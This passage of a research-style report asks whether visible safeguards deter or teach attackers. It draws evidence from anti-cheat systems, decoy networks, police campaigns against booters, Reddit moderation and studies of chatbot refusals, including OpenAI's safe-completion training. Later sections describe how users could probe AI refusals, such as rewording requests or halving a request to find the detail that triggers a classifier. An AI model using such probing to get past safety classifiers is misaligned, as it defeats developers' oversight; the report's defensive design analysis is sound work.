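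These data don't show whether fewer people cheated, because the researchers did not count buyers for each game. If protection doubles the price of a cheat and drives away a third of the customers, there are fewer cheaters but sellers earn a third more. Part of that extra revenue may come from bans. According to 3DM's *《使命召唤》反作弊团队已干扰375个作弊相关实体运营* (2026), Activision estimates that a cheater can spend up to $1,000 a year on new accounts, renewals and replacements for cheats that have stopped working.

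Estimates of the total market are too uncertain to show a trend. Activision has cited $8.5 billion, more than a hundred times the top of the Birmingham range. CriticalPixel's *Activision Cites $8.5B Cheat Economy in Ricochet Post* (2026) attributes that figure to another company, Intorqa. The two estimates probably cover different things, since the Birmingham one leaves out Asian sites, private forums and free cheats. The Birmingham upper bound may also be too low. Court records showed that one site had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the researchers' method gave at most 3,699.

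The correlations also rest on only 11 games, and the ranking mostly measures visible protection. The anti-cheat software passed a test if the cheat failed at once or the software reacted within the same session. Silent detection on a company's servers scored nothing. This may explain why Call of Duty: Warzone, which uses Ricochet, ranked eighth of the 11 although its cheats had the third-lowest average working time.

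Still, this bias makes the main result more useful here. Cheats for the games that blocked most visibly were the most expensive and least reliable. If feedback from visible blocks were enough to defeat a strong system, those cheats should have been cheap and reliable. Cheat developers presumably learn from the blocks, but using what they learn is still hard.

### Does announcing a hidden defence weaken it?

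Activision publicly says it uses decoys, which could help cheaters look out for them. The best test of this comes from network security. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues designed an experiment in which professional red-teamers attacked a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results for 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

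Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of the network, which had 50 real machines. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Two groups also faced 50 decoys, which looked real when scanned but could not be broken into. One group with decoys and one without read a warning that "There may be deception on the network," so the warning was false for the group without decoys.

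| Group | People | Successful attacks reported, average | Detected uses of the most common attack on real machines, average | Failure messages from that attack, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 1,121 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 1,092 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 3,015 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1,098 |

Decoys hindered the attackers. Those who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes and aimed fewer commands at real machines (an average of about 23, compared with 32). When their commands named a target, it was a decoy just over half the time. All of them set off a decoy's alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Six of them stole valuable files, compared with 13 of those who faced no decoys, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

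Attackers who received the warning targeted twice as many decoys with a popular attack tool (3.4 on average, compared with 1.7) and set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Some went looking for the deception. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. He reported that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

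The evidence is mixed for Ferguson-Walter and colleagues' conclusion that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. The warned group used the most common attack on real machines much less, but its average number of reported successes was only slightly lower. Eleven warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the warning slowed people down, but it could also mean that the warning saved them from wasting effort on fakes. It is safer to conclude that a vague warning did not noticeably weaken the decoys.

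A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect. Some people in that group blamed their failures on deception that did not exist, but on average they used the most common attack as often as the control group did. The researchers suspect that such a warning may work better on a real network, where attackers meet more unexplained faults.

The group with decoys and no warning produced nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. The researchers think these people blamed their tools or themselves, and so kept repeating an attack that could not work. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a hidden defence can increase the number of attempts while making them less successful.

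The participants were working for pay on a simulated network, had one day instead of the week or more that many said such a job usually takes, and faced no punishment if caught. The warning was also deliberately vague. In an earlier pilot, people told specifically to expect decoys started more cautiously. The warning in the main study did not identify which machines were fake, and an immediate block gives that kind of information.

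### What carries over to AI safeguards

A chatbot's refusal is close to ideal feedback for an attacker because it arrives within seconds, concerns one particular request, and usually carries no penalty. Anthropic has said that people can probe visible safeguards. Cheat developers, by contrast, often lose an account when a test fails. AI developers can impose consequences too, through account penalties or, as Anthropic does with some biology requests, charges for blocked attempts.

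AI developers can't copy delayed bans directly. While Riot waits to ban a cheater, some players' games are spoiled, but Riot can restore the ranking points they lost. If a developer let a chatbot give dangerous instructions while gathering evidence, the developer couldn't retract them. But it can refuse the request immediately and wait before suspending the account, so that the user can't tell which requests led to the suspension.

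Notices that name a broad subject but not the exact trigger also limit what attackers learn, but they leave honest users with harmless requests unsure what to change. Activision's security check avoids this conflict because passing it requires a player to do what the company wants. Identity checks for trusted access to an AI model could work similarly if they are hard to fake. A developer could explain those requirements fully without showing anyone how to disguise a dangerous request.

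Traps would be much harder to adapt to chatbots. Valve could ban 40,000 accounts with confidence because no honest player's game would read the planted data. Few requests to a chatbot are such clear evidence of an attack. If a developer gave false answers to suspected attackers, some honest researchers would receive them too.

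## Deterrence: when a visible restriction reduces attempts

An attacker can learn from a visible block which attempt failed. Other users learn that there is a rule and that someone is checking, and some of them stop. This effect is deterrence. Unlike reactance, it implies that fewer people should test a restriction when it is more conspicuous.

### When a threat works and when it backfires

Economists and criminologists often describe deterrence as a calculation. A person makes an attempt if

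chance of success × value of success > effort + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose a curious user would pay $20 for a working jailbreak and gives a single try a 10% chance of success, so the try is worth $2. It takes a dollar's worth of effort, and the user sees a 1% risk of losing a $50 account, which adds 50 cents. The total cost is $1.50, so the user goes ahead. If a notice about monitoring raises the perceived risk to 3%, the cost rises to $2.50 and the user doesn't try. The same notice makes almost no difference to someone with a throwaway account worth a dollar, or to a criminal who expects to make thousands.

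A review by the research company NSI (2024) concludes that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour most, its speed less and its severity least, and that these effects are real but usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in the perceived risk of an offence explained about 5% of the variation in people's behaviour. The effect of bossy wording on reactance is about as small, so neither deterrence theory nor reactance theory is enough on its own to predict whether a visible restriction will reduce attacks or provoke them.

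*Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), tries to explain why punishment reduces crime in some cases, increases it in others and often does nothing. In his theory, people feel ashamed and stop offending if they think a punishment is fair and have ties to whoever imposes it. They become defiant if they think the punishment is unfair, have weak ties to the punisher and feel condemned as people rather than for what they did. They then refuse to feel ashamed and take pride in offending again. If the two reactions cancel out, the punishment has no effect. Whole groups can also become defiant over the treatment of one member, as Anonymous did when Sony sued George Hotz.

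Sherman's theory fits account bans better than refusals, which are much milder than a criminal sentence. But its conditions are easy to apply to AI users. A biologist will think it unfair when a classifier blocks a harmless question. A company that has used the same provider for years has ties to it that someone who opened an account an hour ago lacks. Braithwaite (2018) is more pessimistic than Sherman, arguing that defiance outweighs deterrence under most conditions and that authorities should try threats only after better strategies have failed.

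### Warnings on decoy computers

David Maimon and colleagues tested deterrence on real intruders in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014). They set up decoy computers for intruders to break into, only some of which displayed a warning banner. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

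Intruders who saw the banner did not leave at once, and the banner did not reduce the number of intrusions, but it did make them shorter. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but limit what they do to lower the risk of being caught. The banner had less effect on the length of repeated intrusions on computers with a fast connection, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*. The deterrence calculation predicts this, because a fast connection makes a computer more useful to an intruder.

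Two follow-up experiments looked at what intruders did once inside. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, used a message saying that the system was under surveillance. Intruders who saw it were less likely to type commands during their first visit, but only if that visit was long. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, compared intruders with full administrative control to those with only an ordinary user's rights. A warning made the ordinary users less likely to explore the system or change file permissions, but it did not have this effect on those with full control.

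In its summary of the field, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) cites a second team that also found shorter intrusions, but no experiment in which a banner reduced their number. It also repeats a serious criticism, that the experiments could not distinguish human intruders from automated programs. A warning doesn't deter a program, so if most of the intruders were programs, the experiments would understate the effect on people. But an unexpected block of text might also crash a badly written program, and the shorter visit would then look like caution.

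The banners also appeared only after the intruder had broken in. By then the intruder had spent the effort and had something to gain by staying. A chatbot's refusal comes before the user has obtained anything.

### Warnings to people looking for illegal images

Jeremy Prichard and colleagues tested warnings shown before the act by building fake pornography websites and measuring how many visitors clicked to enter. For ethical reasons, the sites did not claim to offer child abuse material. The first trial, reported in *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), used a site that claimed to show "barely legal" pornography, meaning performers who have just reached adulthood. The researchers randomly assigned 419 people who were trying to reach the site to see either a warning or no warning.

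Without a warning, 73% of visitors tried to enter, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. The most effective messages said that the material might be illegal or that the authorities could trace the visitor's internet address. Messages about harm to the viewer or the performers worked less well.

The next site offered men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, found that 60% of men who saw no warning tried to enter. That fell to 43% among men who read that it is illegal to share sexual images of people who appear to be under 18, and to 38% when an animation accompanied the text. The text alone stopped more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have tried to enter. The further drop with the animation may be chance, since the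 trial had only 528 participants across three groups. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, puts such warnings in its top category, "effective".

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), a third trial, compared a threatening warning with messages that encouraged visitors to seek confidential help. Of the 474 young men in the trial, about three-quarters of the unwarned group tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of the groups that saw a message. The threat reduced attempts the most, but the offers of help were nearly as effective, so fear of punishment can't be the whole reason people turned back. An offer of help also implies that somebody knows what the visitor is looking for, and any message gives people a moment to reconsider.

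On balance, these warnings don't seem to have provoked visitors. In every trial, fewer people entered the site after a warning than without one, even though the participants were mostly young men, the group whose intention to pirate films rose after a threatening message. But the sites were unfamiliar, and visitors who left could find legal pornography within seconds. The trials did not track where people went next.

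### The reThink warnings on Pornhub

The same approach has since run on a real website, Pornhub. From February 2021, British users who entered a search term associated with child abuse material saw a warning that such material is illegal, along with details of an anonymous counselling service. In March 2022, a simple chatbot called reThink began appearing with the warning and offered to put users in touch with the service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues analysed the results up to August 2023 in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (2024).

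The share of searches that triggered the warning was 0.101% in July 2021, when users saw only the warning. It was about a fifth lower, at 0.080%, in July 2022, when they also saw the chatbot. In July 2023 Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks, and the share was 0.088%, about a tenth higher than the year before. One would expect this pattern if the chatbot discouraged some people. However, the months compared are a year apart, and the wording of the warning changed twice in the weeks before the chatbot went off.

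Scanlan and colleagues had no figures from before the warnings began, so they could not measure the effect of the original message. Almost 82% of the 2.2 million browsing sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, which they see as a sign of deterrence. But some of the search terms were ambiguous, and many people who typed one by accident would not have repeated it anyway. Users could also learn from the first attempt that such searches didn't work on Pornhub. Without an unwarned group for comparison, we can't tell in how many of those sessions the warning prevented another attempt.

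Sessions also don't correspond exactly to people. The website recognised returning users by a file stored in their browser, so anyone browsing privately would have looked like a new user each time. People searching for illegal material have more reason than most to browse privately, so the data probably overstate how many gave up.

At the other extreme, the evaluation identified 5,637 sessions, roughly one in 400 of those with warnings, in which the user kept searching for abuse material. Sessions with up to seven warnings had slightly fewer such searches towards the end than at the beginning, while those with eight or more had no such drop. Repeated blocks did not make this small group of users more determined.

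In more than a third of the warned sessions, the prohibited search was the first thing the user did on the site. These users usually stayed and watched other videos, which Scanlan and colleagues interpret as a switch to legal material. The researchers could not tell whether the same people later tried other websites or the dark web. The chatbot offering help appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 1,656 requests for information.

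### Police adverts for would-be attackers

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, mostly to young people who want to knock opponents out of online games. Their customers rely on somebody else's skill, as people who copy jailbreaks from a forum do. Many believe what they are doing is legal.

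From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters, services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts explained that these attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on targets in the UK and the United States, using decoy servers that record when booters try to exploit them. In 2017, attacks on the UK had been growing at about 60% of the American rate. While the adverts ran, attacks on the UK stopped growing, while growth in the United States sped up by more than a quarter. UK attacks began rising again a few months after the campaign ended.

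The number of attacks levelled off instead of falling, which suggests that the adverts kept newcomers out but didn't change the habits of existing customers. Collier and colleagues doubt that this was deterrence in the classical sense, because the adverts hardly changed anyone's real chance of arrest. They think the campaign worked by contradicting a widespread belief among booter users that the attacks are harmless and more or less legal.

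Moneva and Leukfeldt then evaluated seven similar campaigns by European police forces in 2021 and 2022. They compared attacks on six countries that ran adverts with attacks on countries that did not. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks were 36% lower than the comparison predicted during a campaign in Portugal and 30% higher during one in the Netherlands. The data are very erratic, so two significant results in opposite directions look more like noise than like deterrence in Portugal and defiance in the Netherlands.

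The adverts alone may not explain the British result. NCA officers were also visiting booter users at home during that period, and a visit shows people that the police know who they are much more convincingly than an advert does. The method might also miss modest effects. In records from one booter, only 48% of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so if adverts persuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on the country would fall by about 10%.

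### Arrests and closures

Police have also arrested booter customers, including 34 people in an international operation in December 2016. The effect of those arrests is impossible to isolate because Hack Forums, the main site where booters advertised, had closed its booter section six weeks earlier, and attacks were already about 30% below the expected level. Attacks stayed low for 13 weeks in all. Collier and colleagues found that news of booter operators' sentences had no consistent effect.

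Closing the sellers' websites had clearer results. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction.

One closure led to something like Sherman's group defiance. In April 2018, police forces led by the Dutch shut down Webstresser, then the largest booter. Attacks fell by 21% worldwide for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume that these were reprisals. If so, the closure gave angry customers a new target without making them keener on booters in general.

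The largest operation began in December 2022, when police seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 returned under new addresses, half of these within 19 hours. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. Some of that fall may have been the usual dip around Christmas. In May 2023 police seized another 11 booters, nine of which they had already closed once. All 11 came back, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

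Unlike a warning, a closure removes the means of attack as well as making customers nervous. Vu and colleagues' data help to separate these two effects. The booters that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, yet the total number of attacks recovered, so most customers had found other sellers or methods rather than being frightened off.

Some fear did last. Vu and colleagues found that the old belief that booters are legal had become much less common on Hack Forums, and that users talked more about arrest. The NCA had also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the aim was to make customers worry that the police might be running the next site they joined. As with Activision's decoys, the traps were hidden, but it was public knowledge that they existed.

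### Displacement

Measures that make crimes such as burglary and car theft harder or riskier often don't displace them to other places, times, targets or methods. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations of possible displacement. Crime moved in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly how far the new protection reaches. Where crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

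Moving to another target is much easier online. A chatbot user can open a rival product in seconds, while a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized booters tried more than one of them. After the 2018 operation, a single surviving booter had about 60% of the market. Sellers also shifted towards kinds of attack that the researchers' decoy servers do not record, so part of an apparent fall in attacks can be uncounted displacement.

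Displacement still has limits. After Pornhub blocked its American visitors, about as much viewing stopped altogether as moved to competitors. Smaller booters sometimes collapsed when a closed rival's customers moved to them. A user warned by one chatbot might also assume that others are monitored and hold back there too (a diffusion of benefits), but only if the other companies' safeguards made that assumption believable.

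### Who stops and who carries on

Visible warnings work best on people who are only mildly interested, like most visitors to an unfamiliar website. They also work on people who were unsure of the rule, such as newcomers to booters. The success of the message about tracing internet addresses suggests that feeling identifiable matters too. Most booter customers were easy to identify, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a public proxy or VPN and none came through Tor.

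People with more at stake respond less to warnings. The intruders with full control of a computer ignored the warning, and established customers of booters kept buying attacks after the police adverts. Professional criminals usually know the law already and have taken steps to hide, so a notice gives them no new reason to stop. The AI users most similar to the people warnings deter are those who try a forbidden request out of curiosity from an account in their own name.

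How much deterrence reduces harm depends on whether it stops casual users or committed attackers. Suppose casual users make 9,000 of a product's 10,000 monthly attempts and succeed 0.5% of the time, while committed attackers make the other 1,000 and succeed 5% of the time. Together they get 95 dangerous answers a month. If a visible warning stops a third of the casual attempts and none of the others, attempts fall by 30%, but successes fall by only 16%, to 80. If the warning also provoked the committed attackers into making 30% more attempts, successes would return to 95, even though the developer would still log 27% fewer attempts than before the warning.

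## Explaining a refusal: effects on rule-breaking and on chatbot users

If people defy refusals they think are unfair, as Sherman's theory suggests, a developer might reduce attacks by giving a reason for each refusal. Users who broke the rule by accident could also learn it from the explanation. But an explanation might annoy users further if it sounds like a lecture, or show them what to disguise next time.

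The best evidence on how people behave after an explanation comes from Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. Each subreddit has its own rules and moderators, who explain only some of their decisions.

### What Reddit users do after a removal

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied post removals in a sample of 32 million posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for AI developers because their explanations are nearly always automatic.

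Shan and Qiu found a similar pattern among about 10,000 users of 40 subreddits, in a study that Alsup (2026) summarises in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*. After moderators removed one of their posts, users broke the rules less often and earned more upvotes. Both changes were larger when the moderators had given an explanation or guidelines.

Explanations also seem to make post removals feel fairer. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 users whose posts moderators had removed. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

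None of this proves that explanations caused the better behaviour, because moderators chose which users received them. Suppose moderators remove one post from each of 1,000 users, half of them newcomers who misread a rule and half troublemakers. Whether or not they get an explanation, 10% of the newcomers and 40% of the troublemakers will break a rule again. If moderators explain the removal to 80% of the newcomers but only 20% of the troublemakers, then 16% of the users who got an explanation will reoffend, compared with 34% of those who didn't, so explanations will appear to have more than halved reoffending. Researchers can adjust for a user's posting history, but not for everything a moderator noticed.

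The outcome is also ambiguous. A user may have no further posts removed because they now follow the rule, hide their violations or post less. Jhaver and colleagues found that users posted less after an explanation, which could account for part of the fall in removals.

### What bystanders learn

Reddit moderators often post their explanations publicly, where other users can read them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, tested whether these bystanders also changed their behaviour. They identified users of two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, who had commented in June 2022 on a thread where a moderator or bot had explained a removal. They then matched nearly 5,000 of these users in each subreddit with similar users who had not commented on such a thread, and compared the two groups over the following six months.

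Bystanders later posted more than the comparison group, and more of their posts were replies to other people. But moderators removed the same share of their posts. Seeing someone else receive an explanation apparently made people more active but no better at following the rules. Shan and Qiu did find signs that users learned from other people's removals, so the question isn't settled.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers had no record of what people read, so they assumed that anyone who commented on a thread had seen the explanation in it. And the comparison group had seen neither the explanation nor the removal that prompted it, so the extra posting might be a response to any sign of active moderation.

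Jhaver and colleagues also suggest that explanations may give users clues about how to avoid moderation, especially where software looks for particular keywords. They recommend that researchers check whether users are sincerely following the rules, and not just count removals. An AI developer who tested explained refusals by counting later blocks would have the same problem, because an explanation that taught users to evade the classifier would reduce blocks and so appear to have worked.

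### Longer explanations and more resistance

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) compared different explanations with each other rather than with silence. They collected 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit moderators and bots sent to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. They used software to score the wording of each message, and treated a user as resistant if moderators removed an unusually large share of that user's later posts.

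Resistance was higher with longer and more elaborate messages, and lower with messages that explained causes or had a warm tone. The results suggest that a short reason is better than a long one, but they don't favour saying as little as possible.

The results also depended on the type of problem. The link between length and resistance was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account being too new to post, which the user can't fix. Step-by-step reasoning in a message was associated with less resistance when the user had got the format wrong, which is quick to fix, but more when the problem was the account. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only when the rule is clear and the user can correct the mistake.

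Wording helped least with harmful or illegal content, the category closest to a dangerous request to a chatbot, and few features of a message were associated with better behaviour there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long justification provokes reactance because it signals to users that the matter is serious.

It is at least as likely that difficult users cause long messages as the reverse, because moderators may write more when a post is especially bad or its author has a history of arguing. The effects also concern a small minority, since most users in the data had no further removals.

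Users who heard from a bot were more likely to keep posting within the rules, and less likely to stop posting, than users who heard from a human moderator. This held for every type of violation, so it wasn't just because bots handle the most trivial cases. Zhou and colleagues think people take an automated decision less personally. If they are right, a plain notice from a safety classifier might cause less offence than a refusal in the chatbot's own conversational voice.

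### How people rate a chatbot's refusal

Experiments on AI have avoided the selection problem by varying the wording of refusals directly. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered a brief denial more frustrating and less useful than one that offered information or redirected them, according to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant made two requests to each of four chatbots, which gave 3,840 ratings in all. The researchers assigned a motive for every request. A participant asking for classic jokes might have to imagine compiling a light-hearted book, or looking for jokes to turn into insults. The chatbot then gave one of five prepared replies:

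| Reply | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short "no" |
| Explained refusal | A "no" with the reason |
| Redirection | A "no" with an offer of related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | A vague or incomplete answer that never mentions refusing |
| Full compliance | A complete answer |

People liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Direct refusals lowered ratings the most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Explained refusals and redirection fell in between. Explained refusals rated slightly higher than redirection, mainly because people found them more transparent.

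Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but it is a mild form of hidden safeguard, the only one of the four restricted replies that conceals the restriction. Participants also rated it immediately, before they could try to use the answer and notice what was missing. The experiment therefore shows that people appreciate getting part of what they asked for, but only modestly supports the idea that they appreciate an explanation.

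The participants also had little at stake, because they were imagining their motives and didn't need the answers. Those playing a malicious role reacted more negatively to a refusal than those playing a harmless one, but the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in character.

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put their own questions to two AI models and vote for the better answer. Pasch trained a classifier to recognise refusals and applied it to nearly 50,000 of these contests. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, compared with 16% for refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, and 8% for refusals on ethical grounds. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals won 4%.

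Users got no answer in either case, but they punished ethical refusals more than technical ones. Pasch's explanation is that a technical refusal is an admission of a limitation, while an ethical one seems to judge the user. But the two kinds of refusal respond to different questions, which may account for some of the gap.

Ethical refusals did better when the request was plainly sensitive, for example about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the user's question. This seems to conflict with the Reddit finding that long explanations go with more resistance. One possible reason is that voters on such sites tend to prefer longer answers of any kind. Another is that the two studies measured different things, since a user can prefer a thorough refusal to a curt one and still be just as determined to get the answer.

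### Moralising and politeness

Li and colleagues found that most of the 16 models they tested refuse mainly by objecting to the request as harmful or wrong, the kind of refusal that Pasch's voters disliked. They sent each model 200 harmful requests and sorted the refusals by the reason given. The other kinds of refusal gave no reason, said the model was unable to help, or cited its developer's rules. Objecting to the request places the blame on the user, and Li and colleagues worry that this leaves people feeling ashamed or provoked, but they analysed only the models' wording and did not test the replies on users.

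Their distinction between rules and ethics is useful because either can explain a refusal, but a company can cite its rules without accusing the user of anything. In Bushman's experiments with programme labels, information also worked better than advice.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance to chatbots directly. They had 158 people imagine telling a chatbot about a plan, such as eating a large pizza or watering the garden with a hose. Some got a blunt reply beginning "You should not", and others got a polite suggestion. For a third group, the chatbot started to criticise the plan, then stumbled and corrected itself. The blunt chatbot aroused more reactance and was less persuasive than the polite one, although people found the polite one dull.

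This matches the earlier experiments on health messages, but here too people were free to ignore the advice. Cox and colleagues also mention an older study that is more relevant to repeated attempts. In it, Johnson and colleagues found that when people refused a friend's request, softer wording seemed more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again.

### Refusals to people in distress

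A bad refusal can do harm even if it provokes no attack. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to judge examples of refusals, then interviewed 16 of them. The users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and the professionals 4.07, both close to neutral on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. They rated the long-term effects of a refusal slightly better than its immediate effects.

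The sample was small, and the examples came from news reports and online discussions, where people mostly describe bad experiences. The interviews are more informative than the averages. Long before a chatbot refused them, users had formed expectations about what it would discuss. Both they and the professionals wanted it to disclose its limits early.

Early disclosure also makes sense under Brehm's theory, in which people defend only the freedoms they thought they had. A reason given with the refusal comes after the user has already assumed they had the freedom.

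These AI studies measured satisfaction, preference or feelings, but none recorded whether people tried again. Only the Reddit studies followed later rule-breaking. Frustration may well lead to more attempts, but a user satisfied with a polite refusal might also rephrase the request, and a furious user might give up.

### Safe completions: judging the answer instead of the request

Developers can also reduce the number of flat refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the request, answering in full if it seemed innocent and refusing if it seemed malicious. This works badly for dual-use questions, which people ask for both good and bad reasons.

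OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks. An older model, o3, answered it in full but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures and said they could enable harmful or unsafe use. It then pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

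If a model judges whether a request is safe, people can benefit from rewording it. Rewording should help less if the model judges its own answer instead, because the dangerous details are the same however someone asks. This may be the method's most important advantage for reducing the number of attacks, although OpenAI did not measure whether users made fewer attempts.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives. In the second, it practises on many requests and receives a score for each reply:

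reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied. A reply counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goals in another way, including through a well-reasoned refusal. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with a reason and useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Multiplying means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and that a bare refusal scores very low. OpenAI's policy still calls for a courteous refusal when users openly say they want to hurt someone, even if the information is general.

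Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same elsewhere, except for a slight decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the failures in that category were mostly less serious. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

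That last gain partly results from how the scale works. It gives bare refusals the lowest mark and awards up to three points for concrete alternatives, so a model that stops issuing bare refusals is bound to score higher. A separate test with human reviewers is more convincing. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with the rest tied. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

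The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. These two models differ in many other ways, so the training can't explain the whole difference, but the controlled comparison also found less serious failures. Safe completions therefore seem to reduce the harm from each successful attempt.

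Partial answers could increase or decrease the number of attempts to bypass safeguards. Users who get a partly useful answer have less reason to be annoyed and may need nothing more, but a determined user may be encouraged to keep going because the goal seems achievable. OpenAI graded replies to prompts it had already collected, so it couldn't observe what users would have done next.

Other researchers are trying to add explanations without softening the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a technique that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, so that the model still declines a harmful request but also explains why and suggests something constructive.

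### Naming the rule or naming the trigger

An explanation can name the rule that a request broke. It can also name the particular word, file or detail that triggered the safeguard, but this helps attackers much more than naming the rule alone.

Many notices don't name the rule that was broken. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a moderation practitioner complains that TikTok tells people only that a post violated its Community Guidelines, and that users can appeal but never find out what happens next. In *Common sense or censorship* (2023), Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a removal with no explanation, a link to the guidelines or a specific reason. Zhou and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that sending people to generic guidelines makes a removal seem less fair, and that a clear explanation builds trust.

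Naming a broad category can also fail to explain anything. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion among users and makers of the forum software Discourse, one participant notes that the software already tells people why others flagged their post, for instance as "inappropriate". Another imagines a user replying, "Whaddya mean, inappropriate?! This post is totally fine!"

Naming the specific rule helps honest users more than attackers because attackers usually know it already. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon learns nothing from hearing that the request fell under the policy on dangerous pathogens, but a student who asked about food poisoning can tell that the classifier put the question in the wrong category, and can then explain its purpose or ask something narrower.

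Telling an attacker which detail triggered a refusal gives them new information. Suppose a long request contains 64 separate details and only one of them sets off the classifier. An attacker could find that detail in six attempts by halving the list each time, but would risk a penalty on each attempt. A notice that named the detail would make those attempts unnecessary.

| What the notice contains | What an honest user learns | What an attacker learns |
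|---|---|---|
| Only a refusal | That the request failed | That this attempt failed |
| The rule | What the safeguard took the request to be about | Usually nothing new |
| The rule and a way to appeal | Also how to get a mistake corrected | Little, unless they can fool the reviewer |
| The trigger | Exactly what to change | Exactly what to disguise |

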